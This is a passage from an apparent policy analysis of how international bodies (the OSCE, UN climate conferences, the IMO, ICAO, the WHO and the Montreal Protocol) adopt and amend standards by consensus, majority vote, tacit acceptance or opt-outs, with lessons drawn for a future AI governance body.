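The OSCE has never used consensus minus one to write or update a standard, even though one of its technical texts, the Vienna Document, needed updating. Under that document, states exchange information about their armed forces and accept inspections. The current version dates from 2011, and Friesendorf and Wolff report that Russia refused for years to revise it. Consensus minus one could not override that refusal, because it applies only to violations, and refusing to amend a standard does not violate it.

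The best-known precedent for adopting a new text over one state's objection is the 2010 UN climate conference in Cancún, where the adoption rested on a ruling by the chair. Parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to an accord among the major powers, and the conference only "took note" of it. The Cancún text a year later contained much of the accord's substance, and only Bolivia objected.

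At the Cancún climate conference, Bolivia's chief negotiator, Pablo Solón, argued that the emission cuts on offer would allow a disastrous rise in temperature, and said there was no consensus. The conference president, the Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not mean unanimity or give one delegation a veto. She declared the texts adopted, to applause. The texts set the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and established the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. Bolivia threatened to go to the International Court of Justice, but no case followed, and governments have treated the Cancún decisions as valid ever since.

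Bolivia was right under the usual definition of consensus. Espinosa's ruling held because the other governments accepted it. They could do so because Bolivia produced a tiny share of the world's emissions and the agreements could work without its help. A chair who tried to overrule the United States or China would probably have had a very different reception.

In 2011 Mexico and Papua New Guinea tried to turn the precedent into a rule. They proposed amending the convention to allow a three-quarters majority vote as a last resort, but the other parties have not agreed. Chairs have instead continued to handle objections case by case. In Montreal in December 2022, the Chinese president of a UN biodiversity conference declared a global framework adopted minutes after the Democratic Republic of the Congo had said it could not support it. At the 2024 climate conference in Baku, the president declared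 a finance goal adopted before India, which had asked to speak, could object. Both texts set broad targets and leave each government to decide how to meet them.

The Doha climate conference of 2012 came closer to updating a binding standard. Its Qatari president pushed through an amendment setting new emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol while Russia, supported by Belarus and Ukraine, was trying to object. The three countries retaliated in Bonn in June 2013 by refusing to approve the agenda of one of the climate convention's main working bodies, which lost two weeks of negotiations as a result. Russia used a similar tactic at the weapons conference in November 2026.

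Doha is still a poor precedent for binding a reluctant state. The Kyoto Protocol allowed parties to adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote if consensus failed, so the president had a voting rule to fall back on when he quickly gavelled the decision through. Each target applied only to a country that had agreed to it, and Russia took none. The amendment also required explicit acceptance by three quarters of the protocol's parties, and it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to regulate.

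## Tacit acceptance: the International Maritime Organization

Explicit acceptance held up the Doha amendment for eight years. It had caused the same problem in shipping half a century earlier, and governments changed the rule there. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is a United Nations agency with 176 member states and is responsible for more than fifty treaties. The two that matter most here are the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers the construction, equipment and operation of ships, and MARPOL, which covers pollution from them.

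### Six amendments that never took effect

The first SOLAS convention followed the sinking of the Titanic, and the 1960 version entered into force in 1965. Ships were changing quickly, and governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, an introduction to how its treaties work, none of these amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force.

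An amendment to the 1960 convention bound no country until two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The convention had needed only fifteen acceptances to enter into force, but the number needed for an amendment rose as more countries joined. A government with no objection still had to find time for the paperwork, and sometimes for a vote in parliament, and it faced no penalty for delay.

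When governments met in 1974 to write a new convention, they included all six amendments. The amendments had enough support to become part of a new treaty, so they seem to have failed under explicit acceptance mainly because governments didn't act on them, rather than because governments opposed them. Few other cases separate the effect of a decision rule so clearly from the effect of what states wanted.

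### How Article VIII works

Article VIII of the 1974 convention made a government's silence on a technical amendment count as acceptance, where it had previously counted as refusal. A government that wants to change a technical rule sends its proposal to the IMO secretariat, which circulates the text at least six months before the debate. The Maritime Safety Committee then meets in "expanded" form, so that every SOLAS party can take part and vote, including any that are not IMO members. An amendment is adopted if two thirds of the parties present and voting support it, and at least a third of all parties must be present. SOLAS has about 168 parties, so in principle a meeting of 56 could adopt an amendment with 38 votes.

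After an amendment is adopted, the secretariat notifies the parties, and the amendment counts as accepted two years later. The committee can set a different period, of at least one year, by another two-thirds vote. The amendment fails if, during this period, more than a third of the parties (at least 57) object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after acceptance for every party that has not objected.

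The tonnage test gives extra weight to the states that register the most ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, whose registries are open to foreign owners, together have more than 40% of world tonnage. With one or two other large registries, they could block an amendment that every other government wanted.

A single state that objects in time does not have to apply the amendment, but objecting gives its shipowners only limited protection. Other parties no longer have to recognise that state's ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers, and inspectors in a foreign port can stop a ship from sailing if they find it unsafe. A government that only needs more time can instead postpone applying the amendment for up to a year, and other parties must still recognise its certificates.

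Governments kept explicit acceptance for the convention's articles, including Article VIII itself, and for the first chapter of the technical annex, which deals with surveys and certificates. A change to those parts needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties and binds only the ones that accept it.

MARPOL works in much the same way. Its sixth annex, on air pollution, has 108 parties. The IMO gives the thresholds for amending the annex in its explanation of the climate rules discussed below.

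| Step | SOLAS, technical chapters | MARPOL, air pollution annex |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Two thirds of parties present and voting |
| Time to object | Two years by default, at least one year | At least ten months |
| Objections needed to block | More than a third of parties, or half of world tonnage | A third of parties, or half of world tonnage |
| Entry into force | Six months after acceptance | Six months after acceptance |
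| Shortest time from adoption to force | About 18 months | About 16 months |

In the five-state example, a two-thirds majority means four votes, so the strictest text the group could adopt would be 8, the same as under consensus minus one. The state that prefers 2 could exempt itself by objecting, but blocking the text for the others would take two objections.

### One amendment and its dates

In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee added the VHF data exchange system, a radio link for ships and shore stations, to SOLAS. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records each step. The dates of the earlier meeting come from DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, a summary by a company that certifies ships.

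| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18–27 June 2025 | The committee approves the draft |
| By 7 October 2025 | The secretariat circulates it to all parties |
| 13–22 May 2026 | The expanded committee, with 125 governments taking part, adopts it unanimously |
| 1 July 2027 | It counts as accepted, unless enough parties have objected |
| 1 January 2028 | It enters into force |

Thirty months pass between the first approval and entry into force, and most governments need to do nothing at the international level in the last nineteen. They still have to change their own law and inspect their own ships.

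At that session, the committee unanimously adopted nine sets of amendments to SOLAS, the codes that SOLAS makes mandatory and a related treaty on how heavily ships may load. Delegates noticed that a new table in the code on lifeboats and other life-saving equipment might have unintended effects on existing ships, so they postponed that part and adopted the rest.

Governments have amended the 1974 convention more than fifty times since it entered into force in 1980. They never succeeded in amending its predecessor. IMO says amendments usually enter into force 18 to 24 months after adoption, but for nine sets adopted between May 2014 and May 2018, the wait ranged from about 19 months to more than three and a half years, according to dates listed by the legal publisher i-law. Much of this delay is deliberate. The committee now brings most SOLAS amendments into force together, on 1 January of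 every fourth year, so that shipbuilders do not constantly face new rules. It exempts the code on dangerous goods from this cycle, and let governments apply the latest changes to that code voluntarily a year early.

Even the minimum of 18 months would be slow for AI.

### A climate rule with a price

The Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from shipping, has tested IMO's majority rule much more than the unanimous votes on radio equipment did. Ships cause about 3% of the world's emissions, and in 2023 IMO's members set a target of net zero by or around 2050.

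The framework would amend MARPOL's air pollution annex. Every ocean-going ship above 5,000 gross tonnes would have to meet a limit on the emissions per unit of energy in its fuel, and the limit would tighten each year. Ships that did better than the limit could sell credits, and those that did worse would have to buy credits from others or pay into a fund. They would pay up to $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide if they missed the easier of two targets. The fund would reward clean ships and help developing countries.

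In April 2025 IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Approval needed only a simple majority, but the draft won almost 80% of the votes cast, well above the two thirds that adoption would require. The United States did not attend the meeting. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the large shipowners' association BIMCO, called even this support "less than impressive" because many states with strong views had abstained.

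The committee scheduled adoption for an extraordinary session in October 2025. If two thirds had voted in favour, the framework would have entered into force in 2027 unless 36 parties, or the owners of half the world's tonnage, objected.

### The campaign against it

The formal rules gave the United States very little power to stop the framework. It had one vote out of 108, and ships under its flag make up only about 1% of world tonnage. Objecting would have exempted those ships on paper, but under MARPOL a party that declines an amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, and other parties must not treat non-parties' ships more favourably than their own. An objection also would not have helped American exporters who use foreign ships, or Saudi Arabia, which sells the oil that ships burn. To avoid the costs they feared, both countries had to stop the framework for everyone.

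The US government therefore tried to sway the other voting countries. Days before the session, three US cabinet secretaries said the government was considering port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials from countries that supported the plan. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* mentions growing reports of bullying during the meeting.

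The opponents also tried to change the acceptance procedure. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance, which MARPOL allows the committee to choose when it adopts an amendment. Under the usual procedure, the framework would have been accepted unless 36 parties objected. Under explicit acceptance, it would have needed formal acceptance by 72 parties with at least half of world tonnage, so a government that supported it but never completed the paperwork would have counted against it, as happened in the 1960s.

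Explicit acceptance was also a problem because the draft set fixed dates, with ships due to start monitoring on 1 January 2028. BIMCO points out that explicit acceptance would have left the date of entry into force open, so some requirements might have applied retroactively. BIMCO had doubts about the framework, especially its economic part, but defended tacit acceptance, which IMO members have used for about fifty years to amend SOLAS and MARPOL. According to the classification society Bureau Veritas, the challenge to that procedure hardened the division among delegates.

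IMO delegates did not vote on whether to adopt the Net-Zero Framework at their October 2025 session. On the last day, 17 October, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. The adjournment was for one year.

An adjournment needs only a simple majority, so the opponents did not have to show that they could defeat the framework itself. They probably could have, because if all 49 states that voted against delay had voted for adoption, 25 votes against would have kept it below two thirds. The Maritime Executive adds that supporters feared an outcome without "sufficient authority", since the owners of half the world's tonnage could have overturned a narrow win by objecting afterwards.

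It is less clear how much of this the United States caused. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, from the engine makers' association CIMAC, notes that 127 delegations took part in the October vote, compared with 103 in April. China and India, which had supported approval, voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea moved from support to abstention. Some of these governments may have had their own doubts, which American pressure gave them a reason to act on. But the text did not change between April and October, and the largest new factor was the American campaign.

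The adjournment also delayed three minor MARPOL amendments that happened to be in the same package. Once separated from the framework, they moved at the normal speed. In spring 2026 the committee adopted changes including a new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic. According to Türk Loydu's *IMO Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 84)* (2026), they are expected to enter into force on 1 September 2027, sixteen months later.

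### December 2026: no vote

When it announced the adjournment, IMO (2025) said members would use the year to work towards consensus, although the treaty did not require it. In spring 2026 nearly 100 delegations spoke on the framework, and the committee invited states to submit new amendments to it. Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said the talks were "back on track" (IMO, 2026, *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*). In September the framework survived another round of talks largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026).

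It did not survive the next one. A working group in late November ended without agreeing on a text, and several delegations now argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex could not contain mandatory payments. IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that it could, if the parties chose to include them.

The committee met from 30 November to 4 December and had reserved the last day for resuming the extraordinary session. On the opening morning, the regular session took over that day. This ruled out a vote because the secretariat had circulated the amendments for adoption only at the extraordinary session (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026).

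The members approved an outline for a new legal text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single emissions target would replace the two tiers at first, then split into two at a date the outline leaves open. The targets for 2028 to 2035 are also open to negotiation again. Shipping companies that miss them could invest in decarbonisation projects, possibly at a profit, rather than paying into the fund, as the original plan required. This idea came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, and a delegate told Carbon Brief that nobody really knows how it would work. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

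Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing that more progress follows in the long term when "the parties come together" (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He said that forcing a decision could complicate later work, such as writing guidelines and setting up verification. This argument has some merit because IMO cannot enforce its treaties. Governments have to apply the rules to their own ships and inspect foreign ones in their ports, and large flag states that had lost a vote could do that job badly.

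The opposite view is that delay has already done a lot of harm. Most countries, including the EU members, China, Brazil and the small island states, still backed the framework as the main tool, according to Carbon Brief. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) says that differences with a handful of countries prevented progress. The island states had wanted a flat levy on emissions and already saw the framework as a compromise. Tonga warned that the new paper merely postpones the major fights until the next session, in April 2027, and Tuvalu's foreign minister spoke of going to the International Court of Justice.

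It is uncertain whether a vote in December would have succeeded, because "most countries" may be fewer than two thirds of the parties voting. If it would have failed, the supporters lost little by seeking consensus, and doing so kept the talks going. If it would have passed, they gave up a binding rule for a weaker draft that may not pass. IMO members are generally willing to vote. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted a resolution on Iran's conduct in the Strait of Hormuz by 59 votes to 2, with 33 abstentions, although that resolution required nothing of the states that voted for it.

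The result in London resembles the one in Geneva on autonomous weapons two weeks earlier, even though only the Geneva body had to decide by consensus. Maggi and Morelli's condition for majority voting is that the losers care enough about future cooperation to comply. That is easy to meet for a rule on ship radios, but harder for a global price on fuel when the losers include oil exporters. The United States threatened retaliation over the fuel price. Tacit acceptance overcomes inattention very well, but when a powerful state is determined to block a rule, it helps only if the supporters first win the vote on adoption.

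### The code for autonomous ships

IMO has also begun to regulate a technology that relies on AI. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, known as the MASS Code. It applies to large cargo ships on international routes and covers automated ships with a crew on board, remotely controlled ships, and ships that make decisions on their own.

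Much of the code is "goal-based", meaning it sets the level of safety a ship must reach and leaves the technical solution to the designer. It took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July 2026. IMO (2026) says the voluntary phase will last at least two years and prepare for a mandatory code under SOLAS.

The committee used this route in November 2014, when it adopted a new SOLAS chapter that made a code for ships in polar waters mandatory. The chapter entered into force on 1 January 2017. New chapters go through tacit acceptance like other technical amendments, and so do later changes to a code once SOLAS refers to it. This allowed the committee to update several such codes in a single session in 2026.

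The timetable for autonomous ships is much longer. The committee aims to adopt the mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032. Before then it wants an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the voluntary code works in practice. In May the working group ran out of time to design that phase, and the committee left the task to its December 2026 session. Several delegations called 2032 unrealistic and proposed 2036. SOLAS amendments follow a four-year cycle, so adopting the code a few months late could delay its entry into force by four years.

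Governments have postponed some of the hardest questions. The voluntary code lets each flag state decide whether the international training standards for seafarers apply to people who steer ships from a control room on land. Mandatory standards for these operators are to follow later, in a treaty the committee has yet to choose. Some delegations wanted firmer guarantees of human oversight, while others warned against rules that might hold back a technology still in development. Developing countries said they lacked the experts to supervise such ships.

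IMO began working on autonomous ships in 2017, so a mandatory code in 2032 would have taken fifteen years. Tacit acceptance accounts for about eighteen months of that. The rest is spent drafting the code, testing it at sea and agreeing on the results, and a faster acceptance procedure would not shorten that work.

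## Majority adoption with individual opt-outs: civil aviation and global health

In civil aviation and global health, a government that opposes a new rule can usually exempt itself while the rule still binds the others. By contrast, an amendment to an IMO treaty fails for everyone if enough governments object.

In the five-state example, two states blocked any improvement on the first standard of 4 because they preferred it to anything stricter. With majority voting and opt-outs of this kind, the other three could move to 8 while those two stayed at 4. Total strictness across the members would rise from 20 to 32, and no state would have to leave. The gain shrinks as more states opt out, so it depends heavily on the consequences they face for doing so.

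### How ICAO makes a standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), is better known as the Chicago Convention. It applies only to civil aircraft, so governments did not have to accept detailed international rules for their air forces.

In Article 37 of the convention, members promise to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and they task ICAO with writing common ones. These common rules are in technical annexes on subjects such as pilot licences, airworthiness, airports and accident investigation. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices across 19 annexes and six sets of air navigation procedures.

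A panel of experts usually drafts a new standard, and a commission of aviation specialists reviews it. ICAO then sends the draft to all members, who have at least three months to comment. The Council, 36 states that the full membership elects every three years, decides whether to adopt it. Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council, or 24 states, must vote in favour. The adopted text goes back to all members and takes effect after three months or more, unless a majority (97 states) register disapproval. No majority seems to have ever done so.

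Twenty-four governments can therefore make a rule for 193. But the convention requires the members to give adequate representation on the Council to the states of chief importance in air transport, so the largest aviation countries nearly always have a seat. They can still lose it, as Russia did in 2022 when it failed to win enough votes.

A proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, and governments and airlines then need time to prepare. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in March 2014, the Council adopted a standard in November 2015 requiring airlines to track large aircraft over the oceans every 15 minutes. Airlines had to comply from November 2018, more than four and a half years after the disappearance.

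ICAO can move much faster when the details are outside the annexes. In February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, because a fire in such a shipment could overwhelm an aircraft's extinguishers. The ban took effect on 1 April, less than six weeks later. The Council could act this quickly because the detailed instructions on dangerous goods are in a separate document that it can amend without the Article 90 procedure. Requests for the ban from pilots' associations and aircraft manufacturers also helped.

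This division of labour is deliberate. In 2013 the Council set out its policy in ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*. Standards should be "broad, mature and stable", with supporting technical specifications in separate documents where possible. The Council may act on those specifications without consulting the members, provided they have been verified and validated. It also proposed to amend each annex no more than once a year, because members were struggling to keep up.

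### In what sense a standard binds

The annexes contain both standards and recommended practices. Uniform application of a standard is "necessary" for safety or regularity, and contracting states "will conform" to it. Uniform application of a recommended practice is only "desirable", and contracting states "will endeavour to conform" to it.

Article 38 qualifies the duty to conform. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard, or considers it necessary to have a different rule, must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days from adoption to say so. ICAO then notifies all other members. The state does not need permission, and it can file a difference years later if its circumstances or policy change.

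A country can thus train its air traffic controllers to a lower standard without breaking the convention, but only if it tells ICAO. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether to call such a standard binding. The firm obligation is to comply or disclose, and a state that discloses nothing is in effect telling every other member that it complies.

ICAO only urges states to report differences from its recommended practices. Its air navigation procedures have a similar status, and ICAO notes that Article 38 does not oblige states to report differences from them. States must still publish significant differences in their national handbooks for pilots and airlines.

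The right to differ has limits. Over the high seas, Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air directly, and no state can substitute its own. Article 33 obliges members to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and crew, but only if the requirements behind those certificates meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state that files a difference may therefore lose that recognition. Sassofia (2026), a company that trains aviation staff, points out that this risk arises only when the national rule is less protective than ICAO's, not when it is stricter.

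### Differences that nobody files

The procedure works only if governments report their differences. In its 2013 paper, the Council called their record "far from satisfactory". The number of notified differences had risen significantly, but audits showed that many states still failed to notify, mostly because they had no working procedure for comparing their own rules with ICAO's. Of the states audited, 52% had no formal training programme for the staff involved. Some governments had trouble interpreting the standards, particularly after translating them into a language that ICAO does not use. Others gave aviation a much lower priority than health, education and poverty.

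ICAO was slow as well. It published the differences in paper supplements to the annexes, in some cases an average of 22 months after an amendment had become applicable, with a range of 8 to 45 months. By then the Council might have amended the annex again. ICAO acknowledged that the delays may have discouraged states from reporting at all, and has since moved the filings to an electronic system.

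The number of differences a country files is a poor measure of its compliance. The United States publishes dozens of pages of differences, partly because it has the staff to check its regulations line by line. A country with none on file may comply perfectly, or may never have checked. In shipping, amendments used to fail because governments neglected to respond to them, and counting silence as acceptance allowed them to take effect. In aviation, the same rule brings standards into force on time, but it also lets a government appear to comply with a standard its officials have not read.

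### Audits and foreign regulators

Since 1999, ICAO has therefore run its own mandatory audits of whether states have the laws, inspectors and procedures to oversee their airlines and airports. The world average score for "effective implementation" has been a little under 70% in recent years, with some countries below 30%. The score measures how well governments supervise aviation, not how many of the standards aircraft meet. It still shows that many countries have not put much of the required oversight into practice.

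ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines, but it can publish a warning, known as a significant safety concern, that other governments can act on. Thailand received one in 2015, after auditors found that its regulator had not properly certified the country's airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped approving new flights by Thai carriers, and later that year the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's safety rating. The Thai government set up a new regulator and put its international airlines through certification again. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

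The FAA makes its own assessment of whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards. If the regulator falls short, airlines from that country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. India lost its top rating in 2014 and recovered it the next year, while Mexico was downgraded in 2021 and took more than two years to recover. The European Union goes further and bans unsafe airlines, sometimes every airline that a country has certified. Its list covered more than 150 airlines in 2025.

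Some governments judge other states against ICAO's standards and impose their own penalties on those that fall short. The convention lets a state opt out of a standard, but these governments can still refuse to let its airlines land.

### Health regulations that bind unless a state rejects them

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar power on paper. Article 21 of its constitution allows the World Health Assembly, in which every member has a vote, to adopt regulations by simple majority. These can cover only a short list of subjects, including quarantine, the naming of diseases, and the safety and labelling of medicines in international trade. Under Article 22, a regulation binds every member except those that reject it or make a reservation within a set period, no matter how many reject it.

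The main use of this power is the International Health Regulations (IHR). They date from 1951, and members rewrote them in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. The regulations require governments to detect dangerous outbreaks, assess urgent events within 48 hours and report serious ones to the WHO. The WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency and recommend how governments should respond. No state rejected the 2005 version, though the United States and India made reservations.

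The WHO's reservation procedure is stricter than anything in the Chicago Convention. If a third of the other parties object to a reservation and the state does not withdraw it, the Health Assembly can refuse it by majority vote if it is incompatible with the purpose of the health regulations. A party that misses the deadline for rejecting a change to the regulations has accepted it, whereas an ICAO member can file a difference at any time.

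WHO members have rarely used this procedure. Between 2005 and the COVID-19 pandemic, they amended the regulations once, in 2014, to make a yellow fever vaccination certificate valid for life. At about that time, ICAO members, who also have opt-outs, were complaining that amendments came too quickly. An opt-out rule makes frequent updates possible, but ICAO also has a standing Council and expert panels that produce them, while the Health Assembly meets once a year with a crowded agenda.

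### The 2024 amendments

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of changes to fix weaknesses the pandemic had exposed. That May the members could agree only on a procedural change, which cut the time for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10 and the time before those amendments take effect from 24 months to 12. They then opened the whole text to negotiation and received more than 300 proposals.

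The Assembly adopted a much smaller set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, the last day of its session. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each government to name a national authority for carrying out the regulations. Developing countries had asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing money. The committee set up in response to US and European Union calls for closer scrutiny of compliance is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". Duties to help others obtain medical products are subject to national law and available resources.

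The World Health Assembly could have adopted stronger amendments to the International Health Regulations by majority vote and let the outvoted countries opt out. Its members instead negotiated until nobody objected, but eleven parties still rejected the 2024 amendments by the deadline of 19 July 2025: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States.

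Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio jointly announced the US rejection on 18 July, one day before the deadline (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). The United States had started the amendment process itself, under a previous president. It left the WHO in January 2026. Argentina, Israel and Italy also seem to have had political reasons for their rejections, chiefly a fear that the regulations would intrude on national sovereignty. The South Centre (2025), a research organisation set up by developing countries, calls the rejections misguided. The text of the regulations supports that view, since it leaves most decisions on health measures with governments.

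The other seven said that their constitutions required parliamentary approval before they could take on the new obligations, and that ten months was too short. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025) records that Germany's lower house passed the necessary law on 6 November 2025 and the upper house agreed on 19 December. Germany then withdrew its rejection, and Canada later did the same. Under the old 18-month period, the deadline would have been 19 March 2026, and Germany would not have needed to reject the amendments. The shorter period made updates faster but turned some slow acceptances into formal rejections.

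The 2024 amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the 2022 amendments, so the longer timetable still applied to them. Shideed and Barragán Montes report in *Update from the World Health Organization* that, after Germany's withdrawal and the accession of Palestine in December 2025, the 2024 amendments were in force for 184 of 197 parties. Nine others had the regulations as amended in 2022, and four had the 2014 version.

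This patchwork creates legal puzzles. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, that level of alert does not legally exist for a state that rejected it. But the procedure succeeded in bringing nearly every country under a new text within sixteen months of adoption. By contrast, the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the Assembly adopted in May 2025, is an ordinary treaty and, as the South Centre notes, needs explicit acceptance. Sixty states must ratify it before it takes effect, and it could not open for signature until members had agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens.

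### Why opting out costs more in aviation

| | Aviation standards | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two thirds of a 36-member Council | Simple majority of the Assembly, in practice consensus |
| Members' power to stop a rule for everyone | A majority can disapprove within three months or more | None after adoption |
| How a state opts out | Files a difference, at any time | Rejects or makes a reservation, within 10 months for amendments |
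| Outside checks | Mandatory ICAO audits, plus foreign regulators | Mainly self-assessment, with voluntary outside reviews |
| Immediate cost of opting out | Foreign regulators may restrict the state's airlines | Usually none |

In practice, aviation standards constrain governments more than the health regulations do, although the health regulations are harder to escape on paper. This is because an airline that flies abroad needs foreign airports to accept its aircraft and crew. A government that lets its standards slip puts that access at risk, and the airline's owners will object strongly.

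A state that rejects a health amendment keeps its trade and flights and remains a party to the earlier version of the regulations. Complying may even hurt a state. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of countries then banned travellers from southern Africa. Early reporting mostly benefits other countries, even though the reporting country bears much of the harm.

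Compliance with the 2005 International Health Regulations has suffered partly because, unlike in aviation, no foreign regulator closes a market to governments that fall short. The regulations gave governments until June 2012 to build basic capacities for surveillance and response, and only about one in five said they had done so by then. Poverty also explains part of this, as it does in aviation.

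Yellow fever is a partial exception, since countries may turn away travellers who don't have a valid certificate. Every party accepted the 2014 amendment on those certificates, and it entered into force for all in July 2016. The change was technical and made life easier for travellers, so it would probably have been popular anyway.

ICAO's achievements owe something to shared interests as well as to foreign pressure. Governments and airlines both want to avoid crashes, and a pilot who crosses four countries in a day needs the same signals in each. In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority voting is easiest to sustain among members who want similar things, and aviation comes close to that. The Thai case is better evidence for the effect of pressure than ICAO's overall record, because the government reformed its regulator after other countries had begun to restrict Thai airlines.

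The pressure is also unequal. Small countries depend on access to the American and European markets, while the United States can file a long list of differences at little risk. Foreign regulators do sometimes act against it. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. But they were responding to an immediate danger, and Boeing wanted to sell the aircraft abroad. An AI body modeled on ICAO would need its members to depend on foreign markets in some comparable way.

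Other countries have little leverage over a state that has already lost access to their markets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian airlines and ordered leasing companies to take back their aircraft. Russia put hundreds of those aircraft on its own register without the owners' consent. Many were still registered abroad, and the Chicago Convention forbids registering an aircraft in two countries at once. ICAO issued a significant safety concern that year, but Russian airlines kept flying the aircraft at home and to countries that would still admit them.

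## Binding majority adjustments: the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two thirds of the parties can bring forward the date by which every party must stop using a listed chemical. Outvoted governments must comply or leave the treaty, whereas ICAO and WHO members can exempt themselves from a new rule, as can parties to the main shipping treaties if they object in time.

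The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone, as do halons, which are used to put out fires. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on these chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol did in 1987. The protocol now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it.

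### Two procedures

Article 2(9) covers adjustments, which change the controls on chemicals the treaty already lists. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must try to reach consensus, but "as a last resort" they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. The United Nations then notifies all parties, and the adjustment normally enters into force six months later. The protocol allows no reservations, so an adjustment binds even a state that voted against it, as Gallagher points out in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992).

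Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. Two thirds of the parties can adopt one, but it binds only the states that ratify it. A clause in the 1987 text seemed to let a two-thirds vote put such an addition into effect, but the parties deleted it in 1990. Governments were willing to be outvoted on dates for chemicals they had already agreed to control, but not on which chemicals to control.

The first big cut, which required parties to halve their CFC consumption from mid-1998, had extra protection. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), it would apply unless two thirds of the parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. States with slightly over a third of consumption could therefore keep it in place.

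### From consumption to a double majority

Under the original rule for adjustments, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. In 1987 industrialised countries accounted for about 90% of consumption, according to ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy. Developing countries could not have met this condition even if they had all voted together.

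In June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced this condition with a double majority, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*. Of those voting, the two thirds must now include a majority of the developing parties and a majority of the other parties. A party counts as developing if it is a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person.

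Of the 54 parties at that meeting, about 24 were developing countries, and a two-thirds majority required 36 votes. The 30 industrialised parties could have won with the support of six developing countries under the old rule, but would have needed thirteen under the new one.

Developing countries thus gained a collective veto. China and India, the most important countries to attract, had not yet joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records India's complaint that the original protocol discriminated against developing countries. India's representative said the new text met many of their concerns, and the Indian and Chinese delegations promised to recommend it to their governments. The same package included a fund for developing countries and a ten-year delay in their obligations, so it is hard to say how much the voting rule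 contributed.

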